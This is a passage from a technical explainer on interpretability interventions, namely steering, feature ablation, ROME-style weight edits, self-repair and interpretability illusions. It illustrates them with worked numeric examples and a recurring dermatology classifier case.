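This success rate is weak evidence about harder cases, because both faults had visible causes and the tool showed the correct answer beside each image, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched. Some of their fixes also left the fault in place. Seven participants turned off suspicious features, but two strengthened features of the right answer. One of the two made CLIP recognize a banana by strengthening features related to bananas. That corrects the prediction for that image, but the text may still influence CLIP, and the same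 change could make it predict bananas in other images.

Before they had sliders, participants could only guess from the ranking which features mattered. With the sliders, all eight tested at least one guess by changing a feature, and six based their trust on how the model responded, which is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. But practice could explain part of the shift, because participants always used the sliders second.

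Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted weights and one thought it fine-tuned the model. These misunderstandings are serious because someone who believes the weights have changed will expect the correction to apply to the next image. Three participants worried that changing one feature would affect others, and one of them suggested showing a global score beside the slider so that users could see how much a local fix worsens results on other images. Such a score would be useful in any tool of this kind.

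### Removing objects, assumptions and irrelevant cues

Some networks have single units specific enough to change directly. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found such units in image generators called generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They compared the map of each unit (a single filter) with the outlines of objects that a separate program found in the picture. To score the match, they divided the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in color, material and viewpoint. In one layer of this generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of a living room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

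A unit that matches trees does not necessarily produce them. To find out, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off and on and measured how the area covered by trees changed:

effect = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with the units off

The researchers needed sets of units because an object usually depended on several. Turning off more of the units with the largest effects removed more trees from pictures of churches but left the buildings in place. Turning the units on elsewhere added trees that fit their surroundings. The researchers also improved the generator by turning off units that produced visible flaws.

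TalkTuner applies the idea to a chatbot's assumptions about its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a panel beside the conversation that lists attributes such as gender, each with the chatbot's most likely value and its confidence from 0 to 100%. If a user clicks an arrow to pin "male", the tool sets the confidence to 100%, generates the answer again and marks it as changed. Users can correct the panel without expert knowledge because they know their own gender. They can also pin a false value to see whether advice about the same problem changes. If it does, they have found a dependence on gender that a single answer would not have revealed. However, setting the confidence to 100% may have a stronger effect than anything the chatbot would infer in an ordinary conversation.

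*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that corrects a classifier for all inputs, whereas TalkTuner's controls work on one conversation. SHIFT finds the sparse autoencoder features that affect the classifier's output, and a human reviewer removes those that should be irrelevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to tell doctors from nurses but relies on the gender of the person described. The reviewer removes features such as detectors of feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues report that this kind of removal helped a classifier generalize better.

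The value that replaces a removed feature matters. Take an invented classifier that predicts "nurse" when this score is above zero:

score = 1 × (ward work) + 2 × (feminine pronoun) − 1.5

| Person described | Original score | Pronoun feature set to 0 | Pronoun feature set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, "she" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nurse, "he" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doctor, "she" | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
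| Doctor, "he" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The original classifier sorts people purely by gender. Setting the pronoun feature to zero makes it predict "doctor" for everyone, because the constant −1.5 was tuned for texts in which half the people are women. Setting the feature to its average of 0.5 makes all four predictions correct. If the expert had tried only zero, she might have concluded that the pronoun feature was necessary.

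Removing features could help the dermatologist with a problem she can't mark as a region, such as a color cast that covers the whole photograph. The network may have a feature for the color cast that she could turn off. She would still have to check that the feature doesn't also respond to the color of the lesion.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Most research on steering now deals with large language models. These models follow written instructions, so a steering method should do something that an instruction can't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering methods do, using 500 concepts and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests.

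A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with the harmonic mean, 3/(1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero rating makes the combined score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of answering the question therefore scores zero.

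| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction from examples and adds it to the activations | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the feature named after the concept | 0.165 |

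Sparse autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from lists of their own features. Part of the problem was that the features' automatically generated names often described single words rather than broader ideas. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept didn't help (0.157), so a feature that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. Stronger steering made every method worse at following the request.

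Later work closed much of the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most of it closes if researchers choose features by their influence on the output instead of by the inputs that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several of these sites, the matched features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, tuned the strength for each feature, and used tags that were simpler than the AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, so LoRA might have too.

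In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that common steering methods do not follow. They trained a steering method, PSR, to imitate this pattern by estimating how strongly to steer at each token. PSR compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

This may also explain why steering works better for broad goals than for precise ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. For personality, a model might have to express autonomy, then express it by describing its own choices, and finally use the word "self-authored". These are scores from 0 to 4 for the larger Gemma 2 model, averaged over personality, sentiment and language features:

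| Method | Broad goal | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Difference in means | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| RePS (a trained direction) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

A constant push in one direction is badly suited to making the exact word appear at one point in the text, whereas a prompt can specify the word directly.

The broadest comparison so far also counts damage to other abilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, with measures that included mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to misuse. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The pattern is visible in how much each method strengthened the concept in the smaller model and how much it reduced the relevance of the answers, both on scales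 from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| PSR, applied to all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

PSR had the strongest effect, so someone who needs a concept to come through very clearly might accept the loss. Difference in means is more worrying. It steered about equally well in all languages, but the answers lost more than twice as much relevance in other languages than in English, which a developer who tested only in English would have missed.

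Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it did not target. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these gains, so they probably came from overlap between concepts rather than from the small disturbance itself.

These comparisons used fairly small models from 2024. In AxBench, prompting improved greatly from the smaller model to the larger one, while the steering methods improved little or got worse, so the gap may be wider for today's leading models. Ordinary image classifiers don't take instructions, so the comparison with prompting doesn't apply to them. Even in language models, steering can test whether a feature affects the output, which prompting can't do. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for finished products.

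### Editing a fact in the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a weight edit that changes a single fact in a language model. It treats one layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is the pattern of activations for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value W·k carries what the model recalls about it, such as that it is in Seattle. The edit has three steps:

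1. Find the key k* for the subject. ROME averages the activations at the last token of the subject's name over 50 short random contexts, so that the key doesn't depend on one sentence.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris. Gradient descent adjusts v*, not the weights, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is close to what they were.
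3. Change W so that k* now gives v*, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − W·k* is the new value minus the value that W currently gives for the key k*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common and is used to reduce the effect of the change on them. The term added to W is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one.

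In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and drops out. If W is also the 2 × 2 identity matrix, it maps every key to itself. Suppose the edit must map the key (1, 0) to (1, 1) instead. The new value minus the old one is (0, 1), so the edit adds the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0) to W. The resulting matrix W′ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
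|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |

The edit doesn't affect the unrelated key, because that key is at a right angle to the edited one. The similar key overlaps the edited key by 80%, so it receives 80% of the change as an unintended side effect.

The matrix C can reduce this side effect. Suppose the sample of text contains ten keys at (0.8, 0.6) for every one at a right angle to it. The formula then gives W′ the rows (1, 0) and (1, −0.02). The similar key now gives (0.8, 0.79), much closer to its old value, but the unrelated key (0, 1) gives (0, −0.02), so almost none of its old value remains. With only two dimensions, protecting one key means changing another more. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid this, but the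 formula still protects common keys by letting rare ones change more.

A second edit can also undo much of the first. Suppose someone repairs the side effect of the simple edit by using the same formula, without C, to make the key (0.8, 0.6) give its old value again. The second row of the matrix becomes (0.36, 0.52). This restores the similar key's value, but the originally edited key now gives (1, 0.36), so 64% of the first edit is gone. Solving for both keys together avoids this, and Meng and colleagues developed a separate method for making many edits at once.

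They tested ROME on false facts that the model had considered unlikely, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit should also carry over to other wordings and leave similar subjects alone, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. These are results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | New answer preferred | Also in other wordings | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
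|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning changed the fact but also changed the answers for many similar subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes prevented most of that damage, but the new fact then often failed to carry over to other wordings. ROME handled both problems well. In a smaller test, 15 volunteers judged text from the ROME-edited model more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from the model with limited fine-tuning.

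These tests are easier than real use. A new answer counted as preferred if the model gave it a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. Each edit was also tested in a model with no other edits. Someone who maintains a model over months would make many edits and would need the facts that follow from each one to change as well. ROME doesn't ensure this. Editing the model's answer to where the Space Needle stands does not change its answer to which landmark stands in Seattle, so the second answer needs its own edit. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model also made up supporting details, including that he invented the first vaccine.

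Meng and colleagues chose the layer by adding noise to the subject's name and finding which activations restored the right answer. A successful edit may not show where the model stores a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the locations found this way were not always the best ones to edit.

### Rewriting a classifier's rule from one example

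The same kind of edit can change how an image classifier treats a visual cue. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wanted a network trained on ordinary photographs to recognize vehicles on snowy roads (*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, 2021). They took one image of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. The key is the network's representation of the snowy road just before the chosen layer, and the value is its representation of the original road just after that layer. After the edit, the layer treats a snowy road much as it treats an ordinary one.

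The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicles in snow, although the only example was an artificial picture of a police van. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The edit could have made the network worse at recognizing things for which snow is a useful cue, such as skis. Of 50,000 standard test images, 246 contained snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. This suggests the edit did little harm on snowy images overall, but the sample is too small to rule out a larger loss in one class that depends on snow.

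Santurkar and colleagues also edited a model to correct the fault that participants in the SemanticLens study corrected with sliders. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP classify household objects as iPods. The researchers used one image with the text and a copy with a white patch over the text, and edited a layer to treat the text as blank. The edit corrected every error of this kind in their test, whereas a slider would have fixed one picture at a time. But the test covered only the word "iPod", so it doesn't show that the edited model would ignore a different word.

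A larger set of artificial tests used existing photographs with altered objects, such as wheels made to look wooden. Edits based on three images from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on one class helped with that class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It used the altered images with their class label, so the network could reduce its loss by learning that wooden wheels mean "car". The edit used each image with and without the change, which gave direct information about what the network should ignore. A fairer comparison would fine-tune on such pairs from several classes and penalize the network when its predictions for the two versions differ.

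The dermatologist could easily supply such a pair by copying a photograph that shows a band-aid and painting skin over the band-aid in the copy. A developer would then edit the classifier to treat the original as it treats the copy. The band-aid should be well away from the lesion, so that the edit doesn't also teach the network to ignore part of the lesion.

### Choosing between steering, a weight edit and retraining

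Steering or ablation is the natural first step because it is fast and easy to undo. The dermatologist could turn off the suspected band-aid feature on a few dozen photographs and see whether any diagnoses change. If none do, a lasting edit to that feature is unlikely to help, although the network may still recognize band-aids through another feature. If some do, the developers can keep the feature off whenever the classifier runs. This is often enough when only one feature needs to change, as long as the classifier remains accurate on photographs without band-aids. However, every copy of the model then needs extra software to remove the feature.

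To change a language model's behavior, it is usually better to try a written instruction first. Steering is worth the extra work when users need to adjust the strength of an effect, or when the purpose is to find out what the model relies on.

A weight edit makes sense when someone can state the correction as "treat this as that" and has too few examples for retraining. Examples include treating a band-aid as skin and replacing one outdated fact. The edited model needs no additional software to run. Its developers should keep a copy of the old weights and test the cases most similar to the edited one, where side effects are most likely. They should also repeat earlier tests after each new edit, because a later edit can weaken an earlier one.

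Retraining or fine-tuning is the better choice when the fault takes many forms or when many corrections are needed at once. If band-aids, rulers, skin markers and the color cast of one clinic's camera all influence the diagnosis, the developers would have to find and edit each cue separately, and the edits could interfere with one another. A varied set of corrected photographs can address all of these cues in one round of training. Retraining is also necessary if the network never learned to detect the right evidence, because the classifier would still be unable to use that evidence after the developers turned off the band-aid feature.

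## What a change in output shows about the network's internals

Suppose the dermatologist turns off the suspected band-aid feature on 40 photographs, and 11 diagnoses change from benign to malignant. She now knows that turning off the feature changed those 11 diagnoses. She doesn't yet know whether the feature stands for band-aids, whether the classifier relies on it for other photographs, or whether another feature has the same effect. She may also correct a fault without recognizing it, as one expert did in the study by Labarta and colleagues.

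Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes three kinds of question about a system. An observational question is about what occurs together, such as whether the feature is active on photographs that the classifier calls benign. An interventional question is about what happens when the feature is set to a chosen value. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether this lesion would have received a different diagnosis if the feature had been off. Doctors can rarely answer counterfactual questions, because they can't treat the same patient twice. A network can easily provide an answer, because it can process the same photograph twice with only one value changed, but it is hard to work out what that answer implies about how the network normally operates.

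### Necessity, sufficiency and the replacement value

A part is necessary for a behavior if removing the part breaks the behavior. It is sufficient if restoring or boosting that part alone produces the behavior. The XOR network from the beginning, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, shows how much the result of a removal depends on the details:

| Input | Normal output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to its mean, 0.25 |
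|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting h2 to zero changes the output only for the input (1, 1), because h2 is already zero for the other three. Someone who tested only those three would conclude that the network doesn't need h2. Setting h2 to its mean, 0.25, changes all four outputs, but this doesn't show that h2 contributes to every answer. For the other three inputs, the change comes entirely from the replacement value, which h2 never takes in normal operation.

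Setting h2 to zero shows what happens if it never detects that both inputs are on, while setting it to its mean shows what happens if it carries no information about the input but keeps its usual average size. Neither value is correct in general. Resample ablation, a third option, copies the value from another, randomly chosen input. Here the copied value is 0 three times out of four and 1 otherwise, and h2 really takes both values. Even so, combining the input (0, 0) with h2 = 1 gives an output of −2, which the intact network never produces. Anyone who reports an ablation should therefore state the inputs and replacement value they used.

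We can test sufficiency with activation patching, which here means running the network on (0, 1), whose output is 1, and copying in activations from (1, 1), whose output is 0. Copying h2 alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, copying h1 alone gives 2, and copying both gives 0. So h2 is necessary for the right answer on (1, 1), but only h1 and h2 together are sufficient.

A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. If the dermatologist's classifier has two band-aid features and either one is enough to produce the output "benign", turning off only one doesn't change the output. If she tested each feature by removing it alone, she would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the output.

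### When other parts compensate

Language models contain many such backups. Their attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later positions in the text, often have overlapping functions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would be an obvious cause of backups.

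The first known case came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and break off just as John gives something to the other person. Three attention heads normally copy the right name, Mary, to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the effect of removing them. Several later heads change their contributions, which partly restores the answer. Two of these later heads normally suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they suppress less when less is copied. Those two heads account for 39% of the repair.

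Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the same thing happens on ordinary text. They first measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token (a word or part of a word). Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the score again:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

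Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network makes up for 60% of the head's lost contribution.

They applied this to every head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens, and found self-repair in many heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head. They also found self-repair in other models, mostly in the later layers.

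Part of the repair is just arithmetic. Before computing the scores, these models divide the combined output of all their parts by its overall size, a step called normalization. Removing a head usually makes the combined output smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

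If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% difference in size therefore hides more than a third of the head's contribution. In many layers, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

The replacement value matters here too. For one head in a smaller model, among the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 on 91% when the replacement values came from other text and on all of them when the replacement was zero. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping. The paper suggests avoiding zero as a replacement, or holding the normalization fixed during the test.

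In another mechanism, removing a head also ends a cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few units often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones differed from one text to the next, so there may be no fixed list of backups to switch off along with the head.

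Because of self-repair, turning off a part may have little effect either because the part is unimportant or because other parts compensate for it. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for researchers who only want to know which parts matter, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. It is a bigger problem for the dermatologist, who wants to show that her classifier does not use band-aids. If turning off one feature changes no diagnoses, she should turn off all plausible band-aid features together before concluding that the classifier ignores band-aids.

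### Activations the network never produces

Changing part of a network can also produce an effect that the part never has in normal use. Suppose all natural activations of two units lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to show that patching can produce activations outside the natural range even when every copied value is natural. They also measured three common methods on language models, including sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two classes, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Stronger steering makes this more likely, and some experiments multiply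 a feature by as much as 15.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which it is not. The network has three ReLU units, adds up their activations, and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero. There are two kinds of input in each class. The intervention adds the average difference between A and B to the activations that feed these units, in order to turn B into A:

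| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention always produces the intended output, but for the first kind of B it does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who saw only the output would wrongly think they had found how the network recognizes class A.

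The activity in unit 3 can also change the network's predictions in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value can push the prediction to a third class, C. After the intervention, this happens once the context value exceeds 0.75, although in normal operation it never happens below 1. A test that kept the context value below 0.75 would not reveal this change. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in other contexts.

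### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

The risk grows when a program searches for the intervention, because the program keeps whatever changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input. The network has three hidden units, a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is y = 2b + c. The output doesn't depend on a, and b is always zero, so the output comes entirely from c.

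Now run the network on x = 1 and copy in activations from a run on x = 5:

| What is copied | a, b, c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| c | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| a and b, each in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between a and b | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Copying along the last direction raises a and b by equal amounts until their sum is 5, as in the other run. This takes a from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. The two runs differ in a, which is disconnected from the output, but the copying changes the output through b, which is dormant. The result is the same as for copying c, even though neither a nor b normally influences the output.

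Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To find where the model represents which name comes first, they used a gradient-based search for one direction that carries this information. They searched in an MLP layer, an ordinary layer of units between the attention layers, and in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their output. Earlier research had found that that MLP layer contributes almost nothing to this task.

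| What the researchers copied | Shift toward the wrong name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A shift of 0% means the model's preference between the names is unchanged, and a shift above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP layer behaves like the mixture of a and b, because it has a considerable effect even though copying the entire layer has almost none. Most of that effect disappears when the part that the output ignores is removed, whereas the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test. Such mixtures are easy to find in this MLP layer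 because it has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the search method's developers dispute this, arguing that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects genuine directions. When they removed that part from c in the copying network, the output fell from 5 to 1.8.

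That number depends on Wu and colleagues' choice not to restore the vector c to full length after the removal shortened it. With its length restored, the three units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5 again. But the misleading mixture of a and b then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in their small example. Their evidence from GPT-2 Small is stronger because the test did distinguish the two directions in that model.

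Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. A percentage shift can look large when the output has barely changed. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts often contribute to one answer, so three parts with this much influence could flip it together. Both points are reasonable, and Makelov and colleagues report both numbers so that readers can judge. The most useful objection is that in a second experiment, about facts, Makelov and colleagues found each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction, like any trained model, needs to be tested on examples that were not used to find it.

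### How often hidden pathways matter

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knows which pathways a real model uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers stayed the same. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways to see whether the success depended on them.

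One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When a planted pathway worked by driving units outside their usual range, a direction found by search worked mainly through that pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but reached 76% in one of the larger models. So a search will often use a hidden pathway, especially when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

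Measuring the distance from natural activations, as Grant and colleagues recommend, did not reveal these cases. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one. They had more success with a test on later layers, which reruns the model while keeping each later unit within its normal range for that answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test worked well for pathways that pushed units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

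They then tested models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, standard interventions produced no such cases, but a search that had to avoid the most obvious directions found some. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes were suspicious.

These results support Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is in ordinary use, at least for these simple tasks. However, in the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations, so natural pathways that rely on unusual combinations could be common without the test detecting them.

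Liu and Chen also tried to keep the search from using planted pathways in GPT-2 Small by penalizing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that came through out-of-range pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, and lowered the overall success rate by only 6 to 11 percentage points. The penalty failed when the search could not use the genuine direction, and the remaining successes still came almost entirely through the planted pathways.

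### Finding a fact and changing it

If an edit to one layer changes a fact, that does not prove that the layer stored the fact. ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, a test of sufficiency that searches for activations that restore the answer after noise has hidden the subject's name.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing result with the success of a ROME edit. At layer 6, the default for editing this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

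The ROME result is less striking than it looks, because tracing had little variation to explain. At every layer tested except the last, ROME raised the probability of the new answer by at least 96% of the possible amount, on average. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

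Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues propose instead that an edit like ROME's can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. Either way, tracing shows where restoring activations brings back the old answer, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can produce a new one.

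The same applies to the dermatologist's classifier. If a weight edit at one layer stops it from relying on band-aids, that is a good result, but it doesn't show that the network detects band-aids at that layer. To choose a layer, her developers should try the edit at several and compare the results on held-out photographs, instead of relying on tracing.

### Several explanations for the same behavior

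Even perfect test results may fit more than one account of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

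They then looked for ways to describe the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "both inputs on" or "at least one input on". On average, about 536 descriptions fitted each circuit's activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical procedures for XOR and looking for units that could represent the steps. They counted a match only if changing the units always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

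Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so the number may overstate how many different mechanisms there are. But that doesn't explain why both recipes passed the intervention test. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was free for alternatives. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

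More tests can rule out some explanations. In the hand-built XOR network, h1 could mean "how many inputs are on" or just "at least one input is on", since both descriptions fit its values of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Lowering h1 from 2 to 1 for the input (1, 1) tests which fits better. If h1 only means that at least one input is on, this change shouldn't matter and the output should stay at 0. The output falls to −1, which supports the idea that h1 counts the inputs that are on.

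Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. For practical purposes, one that predicts the effects of interventions may be enough. If the dermatologist only wants the classifier to ignore band-aids, it doesn't matter which of two equally predictive explanations is true, but it does matter to someone who wants to claim that the network uses a particular mechanism, or to predict its behavior in conditions where their predictions differ.

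### A procedure for testing a claim

Suppose the dermatologist claims that the band-aid feature makes her classifier more likely to answer "benign". The same procedure works for a claim based on an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an output.

1. **Predict the effect first.** Before touching the feature, she writes down what should happen. In the earlier example, the feature's attribution for "benign" was 2, so turning it off should lower that score by about 2. It should change nothing in photographs without a band-aid. She also chooses the replacement value now, so that she can't later pick the one that gives the best result. Running a second value as well will show how much depends on that choice.

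2. **Vary the dose.** She tries several strengths between zero and the highest activation that occurs naturally. If the feature works as claimed, the score should change steadily in the predicted direction. An effect that appears only when the feature is far above its natural maximum is weak evidence about what the classifier normally does. So is a sudden jump, which could mean that another part of the network has become active.

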